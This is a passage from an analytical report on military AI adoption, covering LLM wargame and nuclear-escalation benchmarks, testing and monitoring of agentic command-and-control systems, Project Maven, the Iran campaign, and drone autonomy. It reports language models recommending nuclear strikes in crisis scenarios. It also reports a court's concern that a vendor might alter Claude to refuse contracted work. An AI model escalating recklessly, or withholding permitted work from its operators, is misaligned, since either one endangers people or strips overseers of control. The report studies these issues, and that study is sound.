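League and Dawson also tried Napoleonic wargames, in which the model playing France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of the situation on the board. It seems to have been repeating history instead of reasoning about the game. This would be a particular problem in a search for new concepts, because a simulated enemy that repeats history can't show how a real one would respond to something new.

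The largest test so far, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. In the crisis scenarios, the share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. It put every question to each model five times with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, also found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

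These results show that a plan's success could depend on which model played the enemy, and even on which run the planners looked at. Testing each plan against several models would reduce this risk, although the models may share mistakes learned from similar training texts. Because the benchmark has no correct answers, the results do not show which model behaves most like a human leader.

### What testing can certify

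A force would want to test an AI planner before relying on it. If the system passes 300 independent trials without a failure, testers can be about 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time, because a system with a 1% failure rate would pass all 300 with probability 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. But the result applies in war only if the system and the conditions it operates in stay the same after the test.

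AI agents often break that requirement. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them, all of which agents weaken. An agent with a memory changes as it works, even if nobody updates its software. It may also consult sources or bring in agents that the testers never examined. Several agents can fail together even after each has passed its own test.

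Richard and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not support broad claims about how such a system will behave. Testers may be able to support narrower claims, though some of the methods need more development. For example, they could certify that separate software will block any order to fire outside a marked area, or measure how much an agent's plans for one type of supply mission vary between runs. Neither test would show that a campaign plan will defeat a real enemy.

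The review recommends giving test results an expiry date and continuing to monitor agents in service, so some validation would happen after fielding. It does not assess whether human supervisors would catch an agent's mistakes, which is an important omission because armed forces often cite human oversight as the main safeguard.

### Correcting the simulator with real data

Live exercises and wars can supply much of what a simulator lacks. A force can use the simulator to draw up a shortlist of plans and then test those in the field, so the simulator does not have to be accurate about every plan.

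In the earlier calculation, ten good field trials could help more than simulating another 999,000 plans. Suppose s = 3 and a force tests the ten plans that scored highest out of 1,000 in simulation. If the trials revealed each plan's true value, the best of the ten would be worth about 2.3 on average, compared with 1.5 for the highest-scoring of a million simulated plans without trials. Even if the trials had an error with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the normal difference between plans, the chosen plan would be worth about 1.9.

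Errors in how a simulation models physics and sensors can be corrected in hours. During the 2025 race, the Delft team retrained its programs between flights. After a crash or repair shifted the camera, the team flew the course with one of its safer programs and used the images to recalculate the camera's angle. The X-62A made 21 flights in about ten months, roughly one every two weeks, and its software changed between flights.

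Correction is much slower when each observation requires a large exercise. Halving the random error in a measured average takes four times as many observations. A racing team that records ten flights a day can go from 10 flights to 40 in three days, but an army that holds two large exercises a year would need 15 years to go from 10 exercises to 40. Smaller exercises could speed this up for questions about a company or battalion, but they would reveal less about a campaign.

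Exercises expose breakdowns, lost messages and supply problems, as the US Army's helicopter trials did. But they can't reproduce the fear of death, and the opposing force comes from the same country. Combat involves both that fear and a real enemy, and forces can learn from it within weeks. Liverpool's wartime staff received new convoy reports every few weeks, and drone units in Ukraine now learn from combat at least as quickly.

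Combat data still has to come from a war like the one a force is planning for. Davis and Blumenthal expected the 1991 war with Iraq to provide a lot of information, but thought it would be of limited value for the next generation of weapons. The war also provided little evidence about fighting without control of the air. A force could therefore correct its model of a drone in a day and, if it were at war, its model of a small-unit tactic within weeks. In peacetime, its assumptions about how an enemy's high command would react to a new kind of attack might stay wrong until it attacked.

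## How quickly defence organisations have adopted AI since Project Maven

Armed forces benefit from a well-tested concept only once they adopt it, and adoption took up much of the lag in the historical cases. They have had to adopt AI too, and how quickly they have done so is some evidence of whether adoption is getting faster. The best-documented case is Project Maven, which began as a Pentagon effort to search drone video with AI and grew into the Pentagon's main AI system for finding and choosing targets.

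### From a memo to a war

On 26 April 2017 Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, signed a memo creating a small team to bring AI into military use quickly. American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. By December, units in the Middle East were using the team's first software, which picked out people and vehicles in the footage.

Google, an early partner in Project Maven, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested against working on military AI. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, the data company Palantir stepped in shortly afterwards, so the withdrawal probably delayed the project by months rather than years.

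The project's main product became the Maven Smart System, which puts information from many sources on one map. A user can pick a target, compare the aircraft that could strike it and order the strike in the same program. Staff previously moved this information by hand between eight or nine systems.

| Date | Event | Time since the memo |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | First use in the field | 8 months |
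| 2018 | Google withdraws | about 1 year |
| November 2023 | Part of Maven becomes a program of record | 6 years 6 months |
| May 2024 | $480 million contract for the Smart System | 7 years 1 month |
| February 2026 | Central role in the air campaign against Iran | 8 years 10 months |
| March 2026 | Order to make the Smart System a program of record | 8 years 10 months |

On 7 November 2023 the part of Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency became a *program of record*, which means it has its own regular place in the defence budget, according to the encyclopedia article *Project Maven*. In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the current deputy secretary, ordered that the Maven Smart System also become a program of record by the end of September. An analyst quoted in DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) thought the timetable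 aggressive. In August the Pentagon was still evaluating its "programmatic options", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director*.

The 2024 contract allowed the Pentagon to spend up to $480 million over five years, and a year later officials raised the limit to $1.275 billion. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, shows that about $293 million has been spent, or 23% of the limit.

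The Maven Smart System had more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and about 50,000 in January 2026. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that it had more than 100,000 by September. A senior official told a conference audience that demand had surged with the war against Iran. The system gained more users per month after the war began, but the number of users had been doubling about every six months before January and took about eight months to double afterwards. The war seems to have sustained rapid growth that had already begun.

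### The campaign against Iran

The United States began Operation Epic Fury, its air campaign against Iran, at the end of February 2026. With Maven's help, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in 38 days.

CSIS says the first day's total was ten times what was possible before the Smart System. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, compare that total with the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq and find that the pace somewhat more than doubled. Their comparison is easier to interpret because it uses a real campaign, but the pace also depends on how many aircraft and weapons are available.

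After the first day, the average fell to about 320 targets a day. Finding targets was probably not the limit by then, since Maven could find up to 5,000 in a day, according to a book that Kane and Chaudhry cite. American forces may instead have run short of aircraft, weapons or targets worth hitting. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September that the department still had to work out how to supply a fight lasting three to six months.

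A count of targets also doesn't show whether the campaign achieved its aims. The 8 years and 10 months from the memo to the campaign are the time it took for AI to become central in a war. The exploitation lag ends with decisive use, so it may be longer.

### The January 2026 strategy

In August 2025 Feinberg gave Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, 60 days to produce an AI strategy, according to Potomac Officers Club. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, signed one on 9 January 2026, more than two months late. The memo from the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, told staff to act as if the country were at war and ranked the risk of moving too slowly above the risks of "imperfect alignment".

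Hegseth ordered seven "pace-setting projects", including Swarm Forge and Ender's Foundry, and set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that could waive any internal rule the law did not require. Officials who refused a data request from the Pentagon's AI office had seven days to justify their refusal.

| Order | Deadline | Public result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrate the seven projects with their users | 9 July 2026 | Some launches and trials, but no full account |
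| Give troops the latest AI models | 30 days after each model's release | No published measure |
| Put "any lawful use" wording in AI contracts | early July 2026 | Anthropic refused; other companies agreed to supply classified networks |
| Put leading AI models in the hands of all three million staff | none | 1.5 million users of commercial AI tools by June |

Swarm Forge flew drones at a trial in late June, and officials announced another project, Agent Network, on 25 June. Kane and Chaudhry's claim that the department missed the July deadline and made no statement about the projects' status is therefore too sweeping. But the department has published little that would show the projects worked.

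Agent Network is a set of AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and give commanders options within seconds. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* says commanders will make every decision. CDAO's *Organization*, a page from the Pentagon's AI office, lists the first targeting agents as due "within the first year", so the launch marked the start of the work.

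AI has spread fastest in office work. GenAI.mil, a website that gives staff access to commercial AI models, opened in December 2025. The number of people in the department using commercial AI tools rose from 80,000 at that time to 1.5 million in June 2026, or about 43% of its staff. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, reports Michael's example of a report to Congress that took five hours of staff time instead of 200, but also reports doubts about the quality of the work.

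Many of these people may be light users. When GenAI.mil reached one million users, they had entered nearly 40 million prompts, an average of about 40 each. Trying a chatbot is also a much smaller change for an organisation than disbanding a tank regiment, so these figures are weak evidence of how fast a force would adopt a new way of fighting.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The order on contract wording contributed to one of the largest interruptions so far. Anthropic's Claude was the first leading commercial model on the Pentagon's classified networks, and it supplied the language-model features in the Maven Smart System. Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand to replace these limits with permission for any lawful use.

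In February 2026 the government designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which requires Pentagon contractors to remove Claude from their work for the department. President Trump gave federal agencies six months to stop using Claude. The company sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different rules.

In late August a California judge ruled that the designation under one rule was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other rule. This allowed the Pentagon to continue removing Claude, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The majority thought the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing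 work the contract allowed.

American forces used Claude through Maven during the Iran campaign, so the dispute does not seem to have slowed operations immediately. The delay comes from replacing Claude. According to CSIS, Michael said that the department had depended on a single AI company and could not simply switch on another model, since connecting one to classified systems takes a lot of work.

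By 1 May the Pentagon had cleared eight companies for its most secret networks, up from one. In June, Stanley testified under oath about a version of xAI's Grok that, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran*, played a role in 2,000 strikes. At least one alternative was therefore working within months. The department had to repeat earlier work, but nobody has published how much time it lost.

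### Adopting a tool without changing doctrine

Maven mostly speeds up an existing job. Military staffs found targets, matched them with aircraft and checked the results long before 2017. A change of doctrine would mean using the added speed to fight differently, for example by letting small units make decisions that a large headquarters used to make.

Hegseth's strategy calls for the armed forces to redesign their operational concepts as if today's AI had existed when they first wrote them, and for quarterly progress reports. None of those reports is public.

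Training has lagged behind the software. The US Army held its first week of classes for Maven instructors at Fort Leavenworth on 23–27 February 2026, just before the Iran campaign began. Its specialists were still developing a standard eight-hour course for operators, according to Stenson (2026), in *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*. The staff college planned to add Maven to its main course for mid-career officers. The Army was therefore still developing its training almost nine years after the project began, although most of the system's users had started using it in the previous two years.

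Autonomous Warfare Command, a proposed headquarters for the military's drones and robots, is a better test of organisational change. Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026 and wants it partly operational by 1 October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the project's leaders were to give the services direction on career fields for robotics by 4 December and choose a commander by 7 January. In Rosen's theory, career paths are the crucial step, so the early deadline for them is promising.

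However, Congress must authorise a new command of this kind. If the Pentagon meets its one-year deadline, it will have moved about as fast as the Army did in 1962–63, when it went from an order by Defense Secretary McNamara to a helicopter test division.

### Whether human approval has become the bottleneck

If AI prepares decisions faster than people can approve them, approval will take up a growing share of the total time. The published figures mostly measure preparation. In exercises in 2023–24, about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the output of the best targeting staff of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 people. *Training as the Key Proving Ground for AI Enablement* (Delaporte, 2026) cites US Air Force wargames in which AI cut the time for evaluating options from several hours to a few minutes.

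Neither account gives a separate time for the commander's approval, so neither can confirm the common claim that data now moves quickly while approval takes as long as before.

Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Maven, recalled that analysts used to spend about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. On these rough figures, if software made collection ten times faster and left analysis alone, the whole job would take 12.7% of the original time (3% + 9.7%), making it about eight times faster. Analysis would then take up nearly a quarter of the job. If collection became a hundred times faster, the job would be about 25 times faster and analysis would take up three-quarters of it.

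Armed forces can add more people to approve targets in parallel. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If each needed ten minutes of one person's attention, the reviews would take about 167 hours of work, which seven posts staffed around the clock could handle. Approving individual strikes is therefore unlikely to slow a force that accepts brief reviews. The decision to adopt a new campaign plan is harder to divide, because a few senior people all have to understand the plan and agree on it.

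### China's progress

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) has similar aims. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People’s Liberation Army’s Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed more than 100 articles published in 16 PLA-linked journals between January 2024 and July 2025. The articles concentrate on logistics and on shortening the steps between finding a target and hitting it. The PLA calls the use of AI throughout its forces "intelligentization", and it wants to match or surpass the American military by mid-century.

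Chinese researchers often complain about a shortage of real data, particularly on air combat and underwater operations. They suggest collecting more from exercises, generating artificial data and designing programs that can learn from fewer examples. Artificial data would reproduce any errors in the simulator that generated it. The United States has an advantage because it has recorded two decades of recent operations, while China has not fought a major war since 1979, but most of that data comes from fighting much weaker opponents.

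The PLA authors also worry that commanders do not understand AI well enough to ask it good questions or recognise its mistakes. This adds to an older complaint in the PLA that some officers struggle to judge a situation or make decisions independently. Proposed remedies include standard courses, a library of worked examples and temporary postings to civilian projects that use AI. Wang and colleagues suggest that the PLA might also use AI to make up for weak commanders. That could speed adoption, but the officers responsible for catching the AI's errors would be those least able to spot them.

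China created an Information Support Force in April 2024 and gave it a university in June 2025. Units with uncrewed weapons took part in a military parade that September, which showed that the equipment exists but not that the units can fight with it. Wang and colleagues warn that journal articles may not reflect what the PLA does. No Chinese programme has a public record as detailed as Maven's, so it isn't possible to tell whether China or the United States adopts AI faster.

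### Whether adoption is getting faster

Maven took nearly nine years to go from a memo to a central role in a war, even though it had senior support from the start. On the face of it, this suggests that bureaucracy still determines how quickly armed forces adopt AI. In *Honchoing AI in the Air Force*, Sweeney (2025) argues that armed forces gain more from spreading AI tools widely than from inventing them, and that spreading them requires engineers in ordinary units and leaders who stay in post. Sweeney recommends giving the Air Force's senior AI leader a term of six to ten years.

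But counting from 2017 treats years of technical progress as administrative delay, because the software of 2026 did not exist then. Maven's early programs could label objects in video, while the later system could also summarise intelligence reports and suggest courses of action. In November 2024, less than 16 months before the Iran campaign, Palantir announced that it would bring Claude to classified networks.

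Maven reached the field within eight months in 2017, and the record doesn't show that first use has become quicker since. The delay came between first use and widespread use, and recent figures suggest it has shortened. The Smart System went from its first large contract to a central wartime role in 21 months, and the department gained more than 1.4 million users of commercial AI in about six months.

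This acceleration is probably real, but part of it comes from conditions that may not last or apply elsewhere. Companies had already built the products, senior officials were pushing hard for people to use them, and most users could keep their existing jobs. A new operational concept might require some of them to give up a budget, a command or a career, and the Pentagon has yet to show that AI makes people accept those losses faster.

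### The cost of removing old checks

Kane and Chaudhry agree that many of the Pentagon's old barriers deserved to go, but object that officials removed them without building enough capacity to test the AI systems they then let in. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 repeated the demand to deploy new models within a month. It listed reliability among its aims but assigned no office or money to ensuring it.

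If each of eight companies released a model every two months, testers would have to evaluate 48 models a year, nearly one a week, each with different faults. Kane and Chaudhry also warn that rushed testing can slow adoption later, because operators who don't know when a model fails may learn to ignore it. Others may trust it too much, because a confident recommendation with exact coordinates looks reliable even when the data behind it is wrong.

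On the first day of the Iran campaign, strikes killed at least 175 people at a school next to a Revolutionary Guard base. Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* says the cause was reportedly out-of-date intelligence, and notes that armed forces made such errors before AI. There is no public evidence that AI caused this one. But a faster system needs a lower error rate to avoid making more mistakes. If 1% of targets rest on outdated information, a staff that goes from approving 100 targets a day to approving 1,000 will go from about one such mistake a day to about ten.

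## Whether autonomous forces remove the need to retrain people

An armed force that decides to fight differently still has to build the equipment and train people to use it. Autonomous weapons might make much of that training unnecessary, because a force could change how its drones fight by changing their software. The time saved depends on how much of the fielding stage is spent on training and how many people have to fight alongside the machines.

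### What people have to relearn

Retraining covers several kinds of learning, and the usual times differ widely:

| Kind of learning | Example | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Individual skill | US fighter pilot, from first lessons to joining a squadron | 2 years |
| Individual skill | US pilot of a large drone such as the Reaper | 1 year |
| Individual skill | Ukrainian operator of small attack drones, basic course | a few weeks |
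| Unit drill | US Army brigade, from one full rehearsal to the next | 2 years |
| Staff procedure | The US Army's planned course for Maven operators | 8 hours, before any practice as a team |
| Officer education | US Army staff college, about ten years into a career | 10 months |

The two-year figure for a brigade comes from a cycle the US Army introduced in 2021, which gives eight months each to taking in new equipment, training and carrying out missions. The training ends with about two weeks of mock combat. A brigade that learns of a new concept just after the mock combat may have to wait a long time to practise it at full scale, unless the Army changes the schedule.

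The training times for individual pilots are for beginners, and an experienced pilot can learn a new formation in a few flights. But squadrons have to keep retraining, because pilots get out of practice and move to other posts. Software does neither, and engineers can copy what one drone has learned to all the others.

### Changing tactics with a software update

The best public example of a fleet that could change this way is the US Air Force's *collaborative combat aircraft* (CCAs), jet-powered drones designed to fly with crewed fighters. General Atomics makes one model, the FQ-42 Vengeance, and Anduril makes the other, the FQ-44 Fury.

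Each drone has two layers of software, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*. Flight software keeps the aircraft stable and safe. Mission software turns a pilot's brief order into a series of actions, and the commander of the unit testing the drones called it "essentially the pilot in the seat". A common standard separates the layers, so engineers can change a drone's tactics without altering its flight software. In June 2026 the Air Force chose six companies to work on mission software (Ryan, 2026, *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts*).

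Updating the tactics of a whole fleet would involve four steps:

1. *New policy*: engineers train or write the new behaviour, mostly in simulation.
2. *Regression tests*: testers rerun old situations to check that the change has not broken anything, such as the drone's response to an order to stop attacking.
3. *Safety release*: an official reviews the results and allows the new version to fly and use weapons.
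4. *Distribution*: ground crews load it onto every drone.

Distributing new software is probably the quickest step. On 24 February 2026 a prototype Fury flew a set of tests with Shield AI's mission software, switched to Anduril's in mid-air and repeated the tests before landing.

Flight testing takes much longer. Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, reports that Shield AI's software first flew several of the drones together in November, using tactics for fighting enemy aircraft beyond visual range. That was about nine months after the software's first flight on the Fury, though engineers spent that time developing it as well as testing it.

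Testing is slower with few aircraft. If testers wanted 300 faultless trials in real flight, enough to be fairly sure that the failure rate is below 1%, four drones flying twice a week would take about nine months. A hundred drones flying at the same rate would take less than two weeks, so updates could become faster as the fleet grows.

An accident in April 2026 shows why testers are cautious. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* reports that a prototype Vengeance crashed because of a glitch in its newly designed autopilot. A change of tactics shouldn't require changes to the autopilot, but mission software can have faults too. A faulty update puts the same fault in every drone that receives it, whereas human pilots don't all make the same mistakes.

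Safety release could also be slow in peacetime. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, covers their design, testing and use. It requires senior officials to review any autonomous weapon that does not qualify for an exemption before the department develops and deploys it. But the deputy secretary can waive most of this review for an urgent military need, and Breaking Defense reported that as of 2019 no weapon had been required to go through it. In a war, flight testing would therefore probably be the slowest step, unless commanders chose to do some of it in combat.

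### Small drones that need less skill

Ukraine has reduced the skill its drone operators need by adding *terminal-guidance modules*, small computers that steer a drone through the last part of an attack. The operator flies the drone towards the target and marks the target on the screen from a few hundred metres away. The module then tracks the target through the camera and can finish the attack even if jamming cuts the radio link.

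Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, estimated in 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of these ranges, a unit would need about 1.3 drones per hit instead of about 7. The gain probably varies a lot with the weather, the target and the quality of the guidance module, but even a smaller gain would let a unit with mostly new operators do much more damage with the same number of drones.

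A module handles the hardest part of the flying, but the operator still has to do most of the rest of the job. They must prepare the drone and its explosives, find the way to the target and recognise it, all without being found by the enemy. The module is also hardware, so a force can't add it by software update to drones that lack a suitable computer.

### What software cannot change

New software cannot give a drone a bigger fuel tank, another missile or a closer runway. In early December 2026, four CCA drones flew about 1,785 miles from Nevada to Florida for their first large exercise. They cannot currently refuel in flight (Trevithick and Altman, 2026, *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*). If 1,785 miles is close to their limit, they could attack targets up to about 890 miles away and return, not counting the fuel they would use in fighting. The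 American base on Guam is roughly 1,700 miles from Taiwan, so the drones would need bases much closer to the fighting, with fuel, weapons and maintenance crews.

The supply of weapons is also limited. The Air Force intends to buy nearly 28,000 low-cost cruise missiles over five years, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026). That is about 15 a day. American forces struck an average of about 340 targets a day in the 2026 campaign against Iran. At that rate, with one missile per target, five years of purchases would last 82 days. A real campaign would use other weapons too, and a better plan might need to hit fewer targets, but any plan could use only the missiles already built.

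### RAND's 300 aircraft against 950

In the January 2026 RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues consider how AI might affect the competitions between quantity and quality, hiding and finding, centralised and delegated command, and cyber attack and cyber defence. The importance of numbers is a central theme of the report.

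ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes the report's comparison of two air forces, one with 300 excellent autonomous fighters and the other with 950 cheaper drones. Each fighter is nine times as lethal as a drone, roughly the advantage RAND attributes to Germany's first jet fighter, the Me 262, over the American P-51 in the Second World War.

With unequal quality, a force's strength in Lanchester's model (the square law) is its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers:

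- *300 excellent fighters*: 9 × 300² = 810,000
- *950 cheaper drones*: 1 × 950² = 902,500

The cheaper force wins with √(902,500 − 810,000) ≈ 304 drones left. The arithmetic is correct, but the margin is small enough that the result would reverse if the other side had 317 fighters instead of 300. ScienceBlog nevertheless says the cheaper force wins every time. It also describes the better fighter as killing nine opponents for every one lost, but in this battle the ratio would start at only about 2.8 to one (9 × 300/950) because so many opponents would be shooting back.

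The advantage may exceed ninefold, although RAND suggests that this is about the most either side could achieve against a sophisticated opponent. The Strategist's *Geek of the week* discusses an earlier RAND analysis in which Chinese aircraft were at a 27-to-1 disadvantage. At that ratio, matching 300 of the better aircraft would take about 1,560 cheaper ones (300 × √27).

The square law assumes that every aircraft can shoot at any enemy throughout the battle. Changing that assumption can reverse the result:

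- *One-on-one duels*: strength becomes quality multiplied by numbers, and the excellent fighters win easily, by 2,700 to 950.
- *Separate waves*: if the 950 drones arrive in two equal groups, the excellent fighters beat both and have about 200 left.
- *Limited missiles*: if each excellent fighter carries two missiles, the 300 can destroy at most 600 drones before they have to land and reload.

An older RAND scenario set over Taiwan is an extreme example of the third problem. According to Navy Matters' *RAND Air Combat Report* (2014), every American missile hit and every Chinese missile missed, but the Americans still lost because they could not fly enough missions. Under the square law, the Americans could not have lost, because the Chinese never hit anything.

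The law also fails when one side can't find the other. RAND expects AI to help forces hide as well as search, for example by coordinating decoys and false radio traffic. It argues that combining data from many sensors is an NP-hard problem, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. This argument is weaker than it seems, because an approximate answer is often good enough to aim a missile. RAND argues more convincingly that even a superintelligent system cannot analyse information it does not have.

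The comparison therefore gives more support to the idea that numbers matter a great deal than to the prediction that 950 drones would beat 300 fighters. Software could still affect the result without adding aircraft. For example, a program that brought all 950 drones to the battle at once would help the larger force meet the law's assumptions.

RAND also argues that a larger force might now be cheaper. It estimates that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a simple robotic fighter would. A force needs just over three times as many aircraft to overcome a ninefold advantage, so buying robotic fighters at that price would save money. The Air Force's early target for the CCA was about $30 million, roughly a third of the price of an F-35, and at that price the larger force would only about break even. Officials say the actual cost is lower.

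### People in a mixed force

The first CCAs will fly alongside crewed fighters, so pilots will have to learn how to direct them. In October, *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* (Singsit, 2026) described a test in which an F-22 directed a Fury in the air. *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports suggestions of between three and eight drones for each crewed fighter. At those ratios, 500 drones in the air at once would need between 63 and 167 fighters. A force would have far fewer pilots to train than if each drone had its own, but those pilots would have a harder job. Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, said in December that the service still had to find a way to stop the extra data from overwhelming them.

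Pilots also need to know what the drones will do. Suppose a squadron has practised with drones that always turn away after firing, and an update makes some of them keep going. A pilot who expected the old behaviour might fly into their path or call off a good attack. Designers could reduce this problem by keeping the drones' response to each order the same while improving how well they carry it out. Larger changes would still have to wait until people had practised with them.

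Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, thinks simulations and exercises will be essential to building pilots' trust in drones (Stassis 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*). But CSET's *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* warns that too much trust is also a risk, so good training would have to teach pilots when the drones are likely to fail. Some of those lessons could become outdated with each new version.

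Staff officers would have to relearn their work too. In *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College study, Pfaff (2026) argues that AI changes how people and machines divide the thinking in a headquarters, as well as speeding up the existing process. Officers who used to collect and compare reports would spend more of their time questioning the machine's output. An eight-hour software course would probably not be enough to teach that.

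RAND also expects *mission command*, in which senior leaders set the aim and local commanders decide how to achieve it, to remain useful. It argues that even a very capable AI at headquarters would not make local decisions unnecessary, because the main limit is information, and headquarters and units at the front each know things the other does not. The War College article *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* gives the example of a Ukrainian soldier who uses an AI summary to request a strike while analysts at headquarters are still working through the full picture.

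The argument that autonomous forces still need retrained officers is strongest when the enemy can cut communications. It would be much weaker if headquarters could reliably receive everything its drones saw. Jamming makes that unlikely in a major war, so officers will probably still need the judgement to act without orders, which takes years to develop.

### Production as the floor

A force can train people while factories build the equipment, so the slower of the two usually determines how long fielding takes. If training takes two years and production takes six, fielding takes six years even if no one needs training.

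The CCA programme is fast for a combat aircraft programme but much slower than a software update. Anduril says its drone made its first semi-autonomous flight 556 days after the company was selected in April 2024 (ASDNews, *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software from Anduril*, 2026). The first Fury from Anduril's Ohio factory came off the line in July 2026 (Stassis, *First Anduril YFQ-44A rolls off production line for US CCA program*, 2026). A Vengeance fired a missile from its internal bay for the first time only in late 2026, at a digital target (Stassis, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*, 2026). The drones should begin entering service around the end of the decade.

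| US system | Plan or delivery | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| CCA | 500 by 2032 | about 80 a year |
| Cheaper replacement for the Reaper drone | 100 by 2029, 500 by 2032 | about 130 a year after 2029 |
| Low-cost cruise missiles | nearly 28,000 over five years | about 5,600 a year |
| One-way attack drones for the Middle East | more than 1,300 from January to early November 2026 | about 130 a month |

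At about 80 CCAs a year, the Air Force would need roughly 12 years to buy the 950 aircraft in RAND's example. More money and factories could shorten that considerably, as they did for American armoured divisions in the 1940s. But new factories take time to build, and they need engines, electronics and explosives from suppliers whose capacity is also limited.

Cheap drones are quicker to make, but the Pentagon has still struggled to buy them in large numbers. In August 2023 it set a goal of fielding thousands of autonomous systems within two years through its Replicator programme. A year later it had awarded contracts for 30 hardware and software efforts (Albon, 2024, *Pentagon begins awarding contracts for next round of Replicator*). By most accounts, it had delivered hundreds of drones by the deadline.

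Its successors have done better. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026) reports that American forces in the Middle East received over 25,000 systems, worth about $782 million. More than 24,000 of them were for defence against enemy drones, so the increase in attack drones was smaller than the total suggests. Harper's *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (2026) reports that another programme, Drone Dominance, plans to buy about 60,000 small drones from the winners of its second competition.

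Autonomy saves the most time when a force already owns the drones and weapons a new concept requires. Such a force could probably change how its drones fight within days or weeks, and retrain the people who work closely with them in a few more months. A concept that needs a new fleet would still take years to field at current production rates, even if the drones needed no training.

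## How much unexploited advantage a superhuman planner could find

When a force already owns the weapons a new concept needs, its potential gain is limited by *strategic slack*, the advantage it could get by using its existing forces better. If there is a lot of slack, a faster search for plans could shift the balance of power before anyone builds a new aircraft, but if there is little, the search would find few plans worth hurrying for.

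### The limit that game theory sets

Game theory shows that when one side's gain is the other's loss, there is a limit to what better planning can achieve. Suppose an attacker can advance across a plain or through hills, and the defender can put its reserves behind only one of the two routes. The table gives invented numbers for the attacker's chance of breaking through.

| | Reserves behind the plain | Reserves behind the hills |
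|---|---|---|
| Attack across the plain | 40% | 60% |
| Attack through the hills | 80% | 20% |

If the defender decides by tossing a coin, each attack succeeds 50% of the time, and even a perfect planner can't improve on that. The attacker can also guarantee 50% by choosing the plain with 75% probability. Game theorists call this 50% the *value* of the game.

Now suppose the defender thinks the hills are almost impassable and guards the plain 90% of the time. An attack through the hills then succeeds with probability 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%. The extra 24 points come entirely from the defender's predictability. A player's *exploitability* is the most it can lose in this way, compared with best play. An attacker who exploits a habit also becomes predictable. If the defender realises that the attack will always come through the hills, the chance of success falls to 20%.

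A force can also gain by correcting its own mistakes. If its staff always chose a parachute assault that worked 30% of the time, regardless of where the defender put its reserves, dropping that habit would raise its chance of success by 20 percentage points even against a perfect defender.

A new operational concept adds a row to the table. One example would be an armoured attack that succeeds 70% of the time if the reserves are behind the plain and 50% if they are behind the hills. It works 60% of the time against a defender who still places the reserves by coin toss. The defender's best response is to put them behind the hills three times out of four, which holds the attacker to 55%. The concept raises the attacker's chance of success by 10 percentage points at first and by 5 once the defender has adjusted.

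Nobody can fill in such a table for a real war, and real wars can leave both sides worse off. But the example shows that estimating the size of the slack requires evidence about how far real armed forces are from best play and how much they would lose if an enemy noticed.

### Small forces that overthrew empires

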